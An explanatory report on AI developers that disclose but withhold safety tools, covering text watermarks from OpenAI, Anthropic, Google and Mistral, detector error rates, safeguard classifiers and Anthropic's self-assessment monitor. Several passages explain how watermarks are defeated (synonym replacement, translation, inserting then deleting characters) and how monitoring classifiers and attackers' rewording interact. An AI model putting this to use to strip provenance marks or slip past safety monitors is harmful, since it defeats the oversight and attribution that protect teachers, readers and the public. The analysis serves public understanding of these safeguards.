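# When AI developers disclose a safety tool but withhold it

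## What it means to disclose a safety tool and withhold it

In August 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had developed a text watermark, a hidden statistical signal added to a model's writing as the model produces it, which a matching detector can read. OpenAI gave nobody outside the company a way to use the watermark or check a text for it.

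OpenAI had disclosed the tool without releasing it. Disclosure means telling people outside the company that a tool exists, with or without details of how it works. Release means letting people outside the company use, inspect or copy it. A withheld tool is a disclosed safety tool that the public can neither use nor inspect.

A tool still counts as withheld when the developer opens it only to people or organisations it approves, an arrangement called gated access. OpenAI adopted this approach in October 2026 for textGrain, a newer text watermark. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union and let approved researchers and expert organisations apply to use the detector, which was not available on the public web. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI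 presented the step as a response to the EU AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine.

Calling a tool "withheld" does not imply that its developer did anything wrong. In 2024, OpenAI said it worried that anyone could strip the watermark by running the text through a translator or a second model, and that detection might stigmatise people who write in English as a second language and use AI for help. A careful company could hold back a tool for reasons like these, though whether they decided OpenAI's choice is a separate question.

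### Detectors, safeguards and evaluations

A detector is a program that checks whether content came from an AI model. Some detectors look for watermarks. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who designed a text watermark at OpenAI in 2022, explains the principle in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. A language model picks each word partly at random. The watermark replaces some of that randomness with a pattern that looks random but comes from a secret key. Anyone with the key can test a passage for the pattern without knowing what the user asked.

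Other detectors work without a planted signal. OpenAI built one in 2023 by training a language model on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a human and one by a machine, until it could guess the source from the wording alone. Outside firms can build this kind too, and Aaronson refers colleagues worried about student cheating to a commercial one, Pangram. But if a developer withholds a watermark detector, outside firms can't build a substitute without the key.

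Safeguards run inside a developer's own systems, usually as safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen requests or answers for harmful content. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs one on its chat service that checks for signs of suicidal thinking, so that the service can point the user to help. To make a traditional classifier, staff label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and train the model to tell them apart. The model is never given the written policy behind the labels, so the developer must retrain it when the policy changes.

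OpenAI described a different design in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Its in-house Safety Reasoner takes both the policy and the content as input and reasons about whether the content breaches the policy. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power, so for subjects such as biology, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. OpenAI has not released Safety Reasoner, but it has published gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model built on the same approach. The accompanying technical report lists the accuracy of both in one table.

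A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly. Anthropic tests how Claude handles clear violations of its usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models grade the answers, and people check the grading. For weapons and cyberattacks, Anthropic also tests how much the model would add to what an attacker could already do. Some evaluations are almost fully automated. In Petri, an open-source toolbox Anthropic released in 2025, one model simulates a situation for the model being tested, and another scores the transcript for behavior such as deception.

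The public loses something different depending on which kind of safety tool is withheld. A safeguard can protect people who have never heard of it. A detector helps a teacher or a newspaper only if they, or someone acting for them, can run it. An evaluation protects nobody directly, but it produces a finding that a company or a government may act on. If the tests stay private, everyone else has to accept that finding without being able to check it.

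### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector or classifier works. The detection rate is the share of target items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other items it wrongly flags. OpenAI gave both for its detector in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). On a difficult set of English texts, the detector flagged 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones.

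Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through that detector, and AI wrote 100 of them. The detector flags 26 of the 100, along with 9% of the 900 human-written essays, which is 81. About three in four of the 107 flags are therefore wrong. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the detector flags about 5 of those and 88 human-written ones, so roughly 94% of the flags are wrong. In general, with detection rate *d*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of AI-written items, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. A developer can publish *d* and *f*, but it usually can't know *p* for somebody else's classroom.

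A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, and vice versa. A program that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the program flags an item. Raising that threshold reduces false positives but causes the program to miss more of the items it should flag. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* repeated a figure from internal documents that the tool was 99.9% effective at detecting ChatGPT's output, but readers learned little from this about the risk to honest writers. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms across a large volume of text.

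A false positive from a safeguard classifier typically means that the system refuses a harmless request, but this depends on what happens after the flag. Anthropic has described a two-stage design in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate one. The first classifier can have many false positives because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Its false positive rate alone would make the whole system look worse than it is.

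### The steps from silence to full release

Between saying nothing and publishing everything, a developer can stop at any of several points.

| Step | What people outside the company get | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence stated | Knowledge that there is a tool | OpenAI's text watermark, August 2024 |
| Performance figures given | Results they cannot reproduce | Safety Reasoner, in the 2025 accuracy table from OpenAI |
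| Method published | A description they can study and try to rebuild | textGrain, October 2026, as Rijo reported |
| Gated access | Use of the tool, for those the developer approves | Anthropic's detector for watermarked Claude text |
| Public use through a website | Use of the tool by anyone, with no view of its workings | OpenAI's checker for images and audio, 2026 |
| Code or weights published | A copy they can run, test and alter | gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI |

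(Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model; whoever has them can run the model on their own machines.)

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview of watermark detection for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and certain other bodies, as well as some businesses that must check their own output. Anyone can upload a file to the image checker that OpenAI introduced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

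Developers don't always take these steps in order. OpenAI published its technical report on textGrain and opened applications for the detector at the same time. Google took the last step with the code for its text watermark, which it published, as InfoQ (2026) reported, but stopped much earlier with detection. Aaronson complains that Google heavily restricted who may detect the watermark in text from its Gemini models. Another developer can use the published code to mark its own model's output, but can't recognise a paragraph from Gemini without Google's key.

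Developers can also withdraw a tool they have released. OpenAI put its 2023 detector on a public web page that January and took it down in July, citing its low accuracy. Anthropic went further than the options in the table with Petri by handing the toolbox's further development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company would control it.

The biggest practical change comes with gated access. Until then, outsiders can rebuild a published method and test their own version, but they have to take the developer's word for how well the actual tool performs. With gated access, outsiders chosen by the developer can run the tool on examples and count its mistakes. OpenAI decides on applications for the textGrain detector case by case in the first phase.

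### Four claims that an announcement can run together

When a company announces a safety tool, readers may conclude that the tool exists, works as stated, is in use and reduces harm. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false.

A developer can tell the truth about a tool's existence and still mislead people about its performance. OpenAI's 2023 detector existed, since anyone could paste text into it, and OpenAI was candid about its error rates. Had the company said only that it could now tell AI writing from human writing, its claim about performance would have been false, because the detector missed 74% of the AI-written texts in OpenAI's own test. A true figure can also mislead when its conditions are left out. Rijo reports that textGrain's detector found the watermark in about 95% of 400-token psychology passages (roughly 300 words each), but that detection fell to 17% after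 someone changed a quarter of the words. "Detects 95%" is accurate for unedited text of that length and subject, but badly wrong for text a student has edited that much.

A tool can work well and still go unused. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the Wall Street Journal's 2024 report that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for release for about a year, and that one person familiar with it said all that remained was to press a button. Even if the 99.9% figure was right, ChatGPT's users were receiving text without the watermark.

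A developer can also use a safety tool on only some of its traffic, which is harder to spot from outside. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. During those eleven months, the statement "we run classifiers against bioweapons" was true of the deployed models that carried them but not of this traffic. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic reported it.

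A tool in daily use may still do little to reduce the harm people are worried about. Google put its watermark into all its Gemini text models, but Aaronson judges this of limited use to his academic colleagues, who had been begging him for a way to catch students cheating with AI and could not run the detector. Wider access would have helped only partly. As Willison (2024) pointed out about OpenAI's watermark, there are several capable models on the market, so a determined cheat can pick one that leaves no watermark. To show that a tool reduces harm, a developer would need evidence of what people do once it is running, which a detection rate from a laboratory test doesn't provide.

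### How this differs from withholding a model, and from trade secrecy

AI companies also withhold whole models. The Anthropic report that described the gap in the company's bioweapon classifiers also disclosed an internal model that the company has no plans to release. Withholding a powerful model may be a precaution, since the model can do damage, but withholding a safety tool that works usually leaves somebody without protection.

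A model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company can use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that someone may steal such a model, that employees may misuse it, and that it may pursue unintended goals while working inside the company. METR concludes that the public deserves to know how a company manages those risks, even for models it never sells. A watermark detector on a company server poses far less danger of this kind. The main reasons to tell the public about it are the protection it could offer and the credit the developer receives for building it. The line between models and safety tools isn't perfectly sharp, since a tool like Safety Reasoner is itself an AI model, but its job is to screen other models' output.

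The more familiar comparison is a trade secret, which is information, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process, that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner seldom asks the public to believe anything about the secret itself, and people who buy a soft drink can judge it by the taste. But a developer that cites an unseen safeguard as a reason to trust its product is asking people to believe that the safeguard works. A customer who never sees an attack succeed can't tell whether the safeguard stopped it or nobody tried.

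Commercial motives can still lead a developer to withhold a safety tool. Aaronson, who was working on the watermark at the time, recalls that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike it and leave for a rival. They had grounds to worry, since nearly 30% of ChatGPT users in an April 2023 survey, which Willison quotes from the Journal's report, said they would use it less if it deployed watermarks and a competitor did not. This motive has little to do with protecting a secret, because OpenAI could have switched the watermark on and kept both the method and the key to itself.

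## Detectors for AI-generated text and images

The watermark that OpenAI left switched off dates from 2022, when one of its engineers, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, built a working prototype of Aaronson's design. Aaronson described the scheme in a public lecture that November in enough detail for other researchers to copy it, so little of the method was still secret. OpenAI withheld the working system, which consisted of a version of ChatGPT that watermarked its text and a detector that held the key.

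The text detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 and withdrew that July did not look for a watermark. It missed most AI-written text, and OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on passages under 1,000 characters. It also could not identify the source of highly predictable text, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which looks the same whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The low accuracy of the detector OpenAI withdrew reflected the state of the technology in early 2023 more than a permanent limit on such tools. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source one on a large collection of human and AI-generated text, and most of the commercial ones did remarkably well. Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. It was the only detector that could keep false positives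 to 0.5% or less and still catch AI text reliably. Its results largely held up on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text altered by a "humanizer", a program for disguising AI writing. So by August 2025 an outside firm was selling a much better detector than the one OpenAI had withdrawn.

The Wall Street Journal's report of August 2024 brought the watermark back into the news. The 99.9% figure came from internal documents and applied only where ChatGPT had written enough new text. The Journal also reported that, in a survey OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. ChatGPT's users were warier in another survey, where 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations. The results are easy to reconcile, because the tool would expose ChatGPT's users, while most people would only gain from being able to spot AI text.

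OpenAI gave its reasons on 4 August, in an update to a blog post from that May. It described the watermark as highly accurate, even after local edits such as paraphrasing, but said that translating the text or rewording it with a second model could remove the watermark. More simply, a user could ask ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then delete those characters. OpenAI concluded that bad actors could trivially get around the watermark. It had prioritized images and audio because it saw higher risks there, and it was still considering the text watermark while it researched alternatives.

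One alternative was signed metadata, a record of a text's origin that carries a cryptographic signature. OpenAI expected this to produce no false positives, because a signature is either valid or invalid. But the metadata is attached to the file, so it is lost when a student copies a paragraph from the file into an essay.

### How the 2022 watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, then draws one at random using those probabilities. The 2022 scheme changes only where the randomness comes from. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a newer watermark, gives the formulas.

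A program combines the secret key with the last few tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate next token. It then computes *r*^(1/*p*) for each candidate, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to that candidate, and picks the one with the highest result.

*How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3, and the key yields an *r* of 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey". Raising each *r* to the power of 1 divided by the word's probability gives 0.37 for "overcast" and 0.48 for "grey". The model picks the word with the higher result, "grey". If the *r* for "grey" had been 0.6, its result would have been 0.18, and the model would have picked "overcast". Over many different contexts with these probabilities, the model picks "overcast"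 70% of the time, as it would without the watermark. Sander and colleagues call such a scheme distortion-free.

The detector needs only the text and the key. It recomputes *r* for each token and gives the token a score of −ln(1 − *r*), where ln is the natural logarithm. An *r* of 0.5 scores 0.7, an *r* of 0.9 scores 2.3 and an *r* of 0.99 scores 4.6. The detector then adds up the scores.

In text without the watermark, the tokens are unrelated to the key, so *r* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The scores then average 1, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Over 200 tokens, their sum averages 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1. A sum like this exceeds its average by more than 2.33 standard deviations about 1% of the time. A developer who accepts a 1% false positive rate therefore sets the threshold at 200 + 2.33 × 14.1, or about 233.

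Marked text scores higher because the program favours tokens with a high *r*, but this raises the score only where more than one token could come next. If *N* tokens are equally likely, the program picks the one with the highest *r*, and its average score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, which is 1.5 for two tokens and about 2.1 for four. If only one token can come next, the program picks it whatever its *r* is, and its average score is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

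The table applies this to two invented passages.

| 200 tokens of | Average sum | Chance of passing 233 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text | 200 | 1% |
| Marked prose, with half the tokens forced and half open among four equal candidates | 308 | Almost 100% |
| Marked mathematics, with nine in ten tokens forced and the rest open between two | 210 | About 5% |

Real text is messier, but the contrast holds. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. Longer passages are easier to detect because the extra score from the watermark grows in proportion to the length, while the spread of scores grows only with its square root. Even so, the mathematical passage in the table would need to be about 2,200 tokens long for the detector to catch it half the time.

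Changing one token affects several scores, because the detector uses the preceding tokens to recompute each *r*. The changed token spoils its own score and the scores of the tokens just after it. If the program looks back three tokens, as in an example from Sander and colleagues, replacing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves 0.9⁴ of the scores intact, or 66%. Replacing a quarter leaves 32% intact, and the total score for the marked prose in the table drops from 308 to about 234, which is at the threshold. Inserting special characters during generation and then deleting them defeats the detector for the same reason. The model generated each word with those characters in the preceding text, so the detector computes the wrong numbers throughout once they are gone.

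The 2022 scheme also has a drawback for users. The key and the preceding tokens completely determine the next token, so a model would answer the same question in the same words every time. Later watermarks use a weaker signal to allow more varied answers.

### textGrain, OpenAI's watermark of October 2026

textGrain limits how much of the model's randomness the key may take away. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article from China Science Daily. In Li's example, a model is about to finish the sentence "The weather today is very…" and is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its 50%. Under any particular key the model leans one way but can still write either word. OpenAI sets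 a budget for the randomness that the key may remove, measured as entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a choice is.

Detection works much as it did in 2022. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) gives the formula, again a sum of −ln(1 − *y*) over the tokens, where the detector derives *y* from the key. In unmarked text, *y* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the threshold for 200 tokens is still 233.

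OpenAI began with the European Union, where it said it would turn on the watermark over the following weeks for eligible ChatGPT users on every plan and for Codex, its coding product. Business customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can turn it on anywhere in the world for selected models, but it is off by default. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not name the models or say what makes ChatGPT or Codex text eligible. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't rule out that an OpenAI model wrote a passage, even if the text is unedited.

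Approved applicants can run the detector, which reports whether it has found an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation. OpenAI said it was keeping the detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives.

OpenAI published these detection rates, all at a target false positive rate of 1%:

| Text | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% |
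| Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, before any changes | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

OpenAI described detection as "substantially lower" for mathematics, as expected from the calculation above. On these figures, the tool would probably detect 400 tokens of ChatGPT prose that a student pasted in unchanged, but would probably miss the same text if the student replaced one word in four. Li similarly expects the tool to deter people from circulating AI text unedited, but to do little against careful rewriting.

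OpenAI's decision to deploy textGrain makes its 2024 reasons for withholding an older watermark look weaker. It had called the older watermark too easy to evade, while saying that it held up against paraphrasing. Swapping in synonyms can be enough to defeat textGrain, and OpenAI still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The clearest change between the two decisions is that EU law now requires a machine-readable mark. OpenAI's earlier worries may have been sincere, but they weren't enough to rule out deployment.

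Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain's design also makes its watermark harder to detect than the 2022 scheme's in heavily edited text. They assume that as the number of tokens *n* grows, the share still carrying the mark shrinks like *n*^(−*a*) and the language model's uncertainty about each token shrinks like *n*^(−*b*). Under these conditions, some detector can find the 2022 watermark in long texts if 2*a* + *b* is below 1. For the basic version of textGrain, *a* + *b* must be below 1/2, which is stricter whenever *b* is above zero.

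Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.3, so that roughly 6% of the tokens in a 10,000-token text still carry the mark. The 2022 scheme passes its test at 0.9, and textGrain fails at 0.6. A detector that only adds up scores would miss both watermarks, so the older scheme's advantage appears only with a more elaborate detector. The result applies as texts grow without limit, and it gives no percentage for an ordinary essay. The paper traces the loss to a particular feature of how textGrain divides up the model's choices. A toy watermark built for the paper removes exactly as much randomness and stays detectable where textGrain doesn't, so OpenAI could in principle keep the variety and lose less of the signal.

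They could do this work because OpenAI had published the method. OpenAI has also promised to release the technology as open source, but Sander and colleagues noted in their October 2026 paper that textGrain's code was not yet public. Outsiders who want to test it must build their own copy from the technical report. Releasing the code would let them check that copy against the original, though they still couldn't recognise text from ChatGPT without OpenAI's key.

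### Why 80% and 99.9% can't be compared

A detection rate of 80% may not be a real drop from the 99.9% in OpenAI's older documents. The Journal reported the 99.9% figure without a false positive rate, and its only condition on length was that ChatGPT had written enough new text.

Length alone could explain the gap. If a watermark is detectable in 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false positive rate, the square-root rule implies detection in 99.9% of passages of about 600 tokens, provided the model has equal freedom in choosing words in every passage. Real passages vary, so the true length would be greater. The same rule predicts 98% at 400 tokens, where OpenAI measured about 95%. Still, textGrain might well reach 99.9% detection on a few pages of unedited prose. The older watermark might have been detectable in only 80% of 200-token psychology passages from a current model, but OpenAI has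 published nothing that would settle the question.

Detection rates also depend on the model and the text. Sander and colleagues at Meta built their own version of textGrain and tested it on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, using a collection of requests for simple explanations. At 200 tokens they detected 89% of the answers, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. OpenAI reported a lower detection rate at the same length, even with a false positive rate ten times as high. The difference probably arose because the small model had more freedom in answering those questions, or because the two teams set the watermark to different strengths. Bias is a less likely explanation, since Meta's researchers had no reason to favor a rival's watermark.

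Detection rates measured in the laboratory, even carefully, can be higher than those in a live product. To save time, many developers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Replacement tokens may lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. When Sander and colleagues added standard speculative decoding, detection of textGrain fell from 89% to 67%. With the method OpenAI designed for textGrain, detection was 84%, but the model produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. Estimating how often the detector would catch real ChatGPT text therefore requires knowing how OpenAI serves the model as well as how the watermark works.

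### Anthropic, Google and Mistral

Four large developers now mark text by default in at least some of their products, and three of them restrict who can check for the mark.

| Developer | Text marked by default | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some businesses |
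| Google | Text from Gemini models | A restricted group |
| Mistral | Text from Vibe, its assistant | Anyone |

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) describes as an open-source approach from Google DeepMind. The model draws several candidates for the next token, and a knockout tournament picks one, with keyed random numbers deciding each match. Anthropic traces this family of methods to Aaronson's 2022 proposal, so two of OpenAI's main competitors now mark their text with a descendant of the idea that OpenAI shelved.

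The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Anthropic disclosed Claude's watermark in a help centre update, without a product announcement, and that users can't turn it off. Anthropic explained the method in August 2026 and said it was marking text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Two months later, OpenAI found a way to limit ChatGPT's mark to one region.

Anthropic has since extended the watermark to models it released before the EU rule took effect. Its help page now lists 19 models, but Anthropic warns there that six of the older ones may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how random the model's word choices are. A business customer using those six models therefore has a simple way to weaken the watermark without editing the text.

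In August, Anthropic promised a detection service "soon". In late November, Stellman (2026) observed in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people could not yet test a passage. By December, Anthropic was still limiting the service to a private preview for eligible organisations.

Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. OpenAI has told the public more about textGrain's accuracy than Anthropic has about the accuracy of a watermark that runs worldwide. Anthropic did cite evidence about the quality of watermarked writing. Google DeepMind had served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant change in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That result offers users some reassurance, but a teacher can't use it to judge how often the detector is wrong.

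Anthropic is clearer about what a positive result means. The result shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If a person asks Claude to correct only the grammar, most of the words are still the person's own, and the few corrections may leave too little signal to detect. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so if a novelist wrote a book in French and had Claude translate it into English, the whole English text would be marked. textGrain doesn't separate writing from editing either. According to 樊, even a light polish by an OpenAI model leaves some watermark, and the detector can't measure how much of the passage a human wrote.

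Google has widened access to its watermark detection in stages. In May 2025 it gave early testers a portal called SynthID Detector, which checks images, audio, video and text for Google's watermarks, and opened a waiting list for journalists and researchers. That November it let anyone upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Google did not follow this with a public check for Gemini's text, which is why Aaronson complained that his colleagues had no way to use the watermark against cheating.

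Mistral, a French developer, went further with text on 2 December 2026, when it announced a public verification page and a detection API in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. Together, they check for Mistral's watermark and its signed metadata. Marking is always on in Vibe, including for other companies' models that Mistral hosts there, except for Mistral's own models for reading scanned text and transcribing speech. It is off by default for customers who use the API or Studio, Mistral's platform for building AI products. Customers who run the models on their own machines can also use the tools, but they have to create and manage their own keys. Anyone can therefore run the check, but much of the text from Mistral's models may have no mark to find.

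Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* described the technique the same day. Keyrings, the watermark, builds on the 2022 scheme. It holds several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request, so the same question can get different answers. TextOrca, the detector, reports a p-value, the probability that text without the watermark would score at least as high by chance. Mistral erred on the side of overstating that probability. A computer has checked the proofs of the method's guarantees. Mistral had released an earlier watermarking package as open source that summer.

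A machine-checked proof can establish that the false positive calculation is right under its assumptions, but Mistral had to measure how often the detector catches marked text. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 91% to 95% of marked 256-token responses, more than comparable versions of SynthID-Text, textGrain and Meta's TextSeal2.

Mistral was the third developer in three months to find that its own watermark did at least as well as competing ones. OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but the documents Rijo read gave no figures for the comparison. Sander and colleagues reported 91% for TextSeal2 against 89% for textGrain and SynthID-Text at 200 tokens, a difference well within the margins of error. TextSeal2's lead was much larger when they added speculative decoding. Each team chose its own model,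 text and settings, and had to set up its rivals' methods itself. Even if every team reported its results honestly, a buyer could not use them to determine which watermark is best.

Meta's comparison is the easiest for outsiders to rerun because the company has published its code. TextSeal2 also allows partial public access by merging two keys. The developer can publish one so that anyone can run a weaker test, and keep the other for a full-strength check.

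### Images and audio

OpenAI handled images similarly, though it has given the public more access to its checks. In May 2024 it invited research laboratories and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to a classifier that estimated whether an image came from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of images not made by AI. Compression, cropping and changes in colour saturation had little effect on its performance.

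The classifier did worse at telling one AI model from another. It attributed between 5% and 10% of images from other companies' generators to DALL·E 3. These errors matter a great deal to someone tracing a fake to its source, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether an image is synthetic. OpenAI published these figures when it opened applications, and said it wanted independent researchers to assess how well the classifier worked and where it might fail.

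In May 2026, OpenAI previewed a different kind of tool for the public, a verification page that looks for marks OpenAI itself has added to an image. One is a Content Credential, signed metadata in a format from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The other is Google's SynthID image watermark, which OpenAI adopted through a partnership with Google. The metadata carries more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI presented the page as building on what it had learned from the 2024 classifier, but did not release the classifier with it. A researcher who wanted to examine an old or unmarked DALL·E 3 image with the classifier would still have had to ask for access to it.

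OpenAI extended the page to audio at the end of July 2026 and added an API so that organisations could build the check into their own systems. When the tool finds no mark, it does not indicate whether OpenAI's models made the file. According to OpenAI, a mark may be missing because the file predates the marks or came from an unsupported product, someone stripped the metadata, edits degraded the watermark, or an audio clip is too short.

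Anthropic also offers a free public checker that works on files but not text. As *Check if a file was made with Claude* explains, the checker reads Content Credentials in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device.

The technology explains part of this difference. A checker for signed metadata is unlikely to produce false accusations because it reports nothing when the signature is missing. A text detector turns a statistical score into a yes or a no, and at a 1% false positive rate it would wrongly flag about 10 of every 1,000 unmarked essays. OpenAI also says text needed separate treatment because people can easily rewrite, translate or edit it. Mistral warned that its text detector could produce both false positives and false negatives, but still put it on the public web.

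## Safeguards that run inside a developer's own systems

A safeguard classifier scores a request, an answer or both for likely harm, and the developer can attach different actions to different scores. Suppose a classifier gives three requests scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95, and the developer sends anything above 0.5 to a human reviewer and blocks anything above 0.9. The first two users get an answer and the third gets a refusal. The second user doesn't know that a reviewer will look at the conversation. If the developer lowers the blocking threshold to 0.55, the second user also gets a refusal, and can't tell whether the threshold or the classifier has changed.

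Some safeguards act on the model's output. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI runs a monitor on the finished picture and, if the picture breaks the rules, blocks it before the user sees it.

People outside the company can send a thousand harmless questions and count the refusals, although some of those come from the model itself, which developers also train to decline harmful requests. They can't see the classifier's thresholds or find out which traffic it covers. They also can't reliably count the cases it misses, because a user who gets a harmful answer doesn't know whether the system has silently flagged the conversation. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a paper by independent researchers who tested misuse detectors, calls for much closer study of monitoring systems, but the researchers had no access to those of the leading companies.

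### Self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer safeguards, which produces assessments of conversations rather than refusals that could be counted. The system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude replies by stating whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason.

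Users never see this exchange, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), and it does not become part of the later conversation. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing work because Claude has just processed the conversation, while a separate safety model would have to read it from the start.

Anthropic measured self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 by comparing it with a stronger classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is also a private Anthropic tool, so the 78% measures agreement between two tools that readers can't inspect. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80 of every 100 harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. Self-assessment would catch about 62 of those 80, plus anywhere from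 none to all of the other 20, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. To narrow that range, readers would need to know how often the stronger classifier agrees with careful human reviewers.

Most conversations are harmless, so flagging even 1% of them produces many false alarms. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others. More than nine in ten of its flags would therefore be on conversations the stronger classifier wouldn't flag. That helps explain why Anthropic doesn't act on single flags. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

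Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks, but it cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who gets a refusal knows at once that something triggered it and can try different wording, whereas silent flagging gives the attacker no feedback.

Anthropic has disclosed a fair amount about how it trained the tool. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic then refined Claude's assessments with reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for choosing the right category of harm and for giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud out of the training, Claude still caught almost as many cases of the omitted type. Across four models of different sizes, the share caught rose from about 16% for the smallest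 to 96% for the largest, at the same 1% false positive rate.

Anthropic did not publish the real instruction. The one in the post, "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation", is an illustration. Outsiders could use the published method to build something similar, but they could not check the 78% figure. Because Claude learned from another model's assessments, it may also have picked up that model's blind spots, and comparing it with a classifier that shares them would not reveal them.

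The cases Anthropic says it found are better evidence, because they don't depend on the stronger classifier. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that collects such reports. In September 2026 it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude to automate scams. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the tool has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If so, it strengthens Anthropic's defences, whatever its exact detection rate.

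### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about the classifiers it uses to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers after their "constitution", a set of written rules on what Claude may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic uses a model to turn the rules into artificial examples, then trains the classifiers on them.

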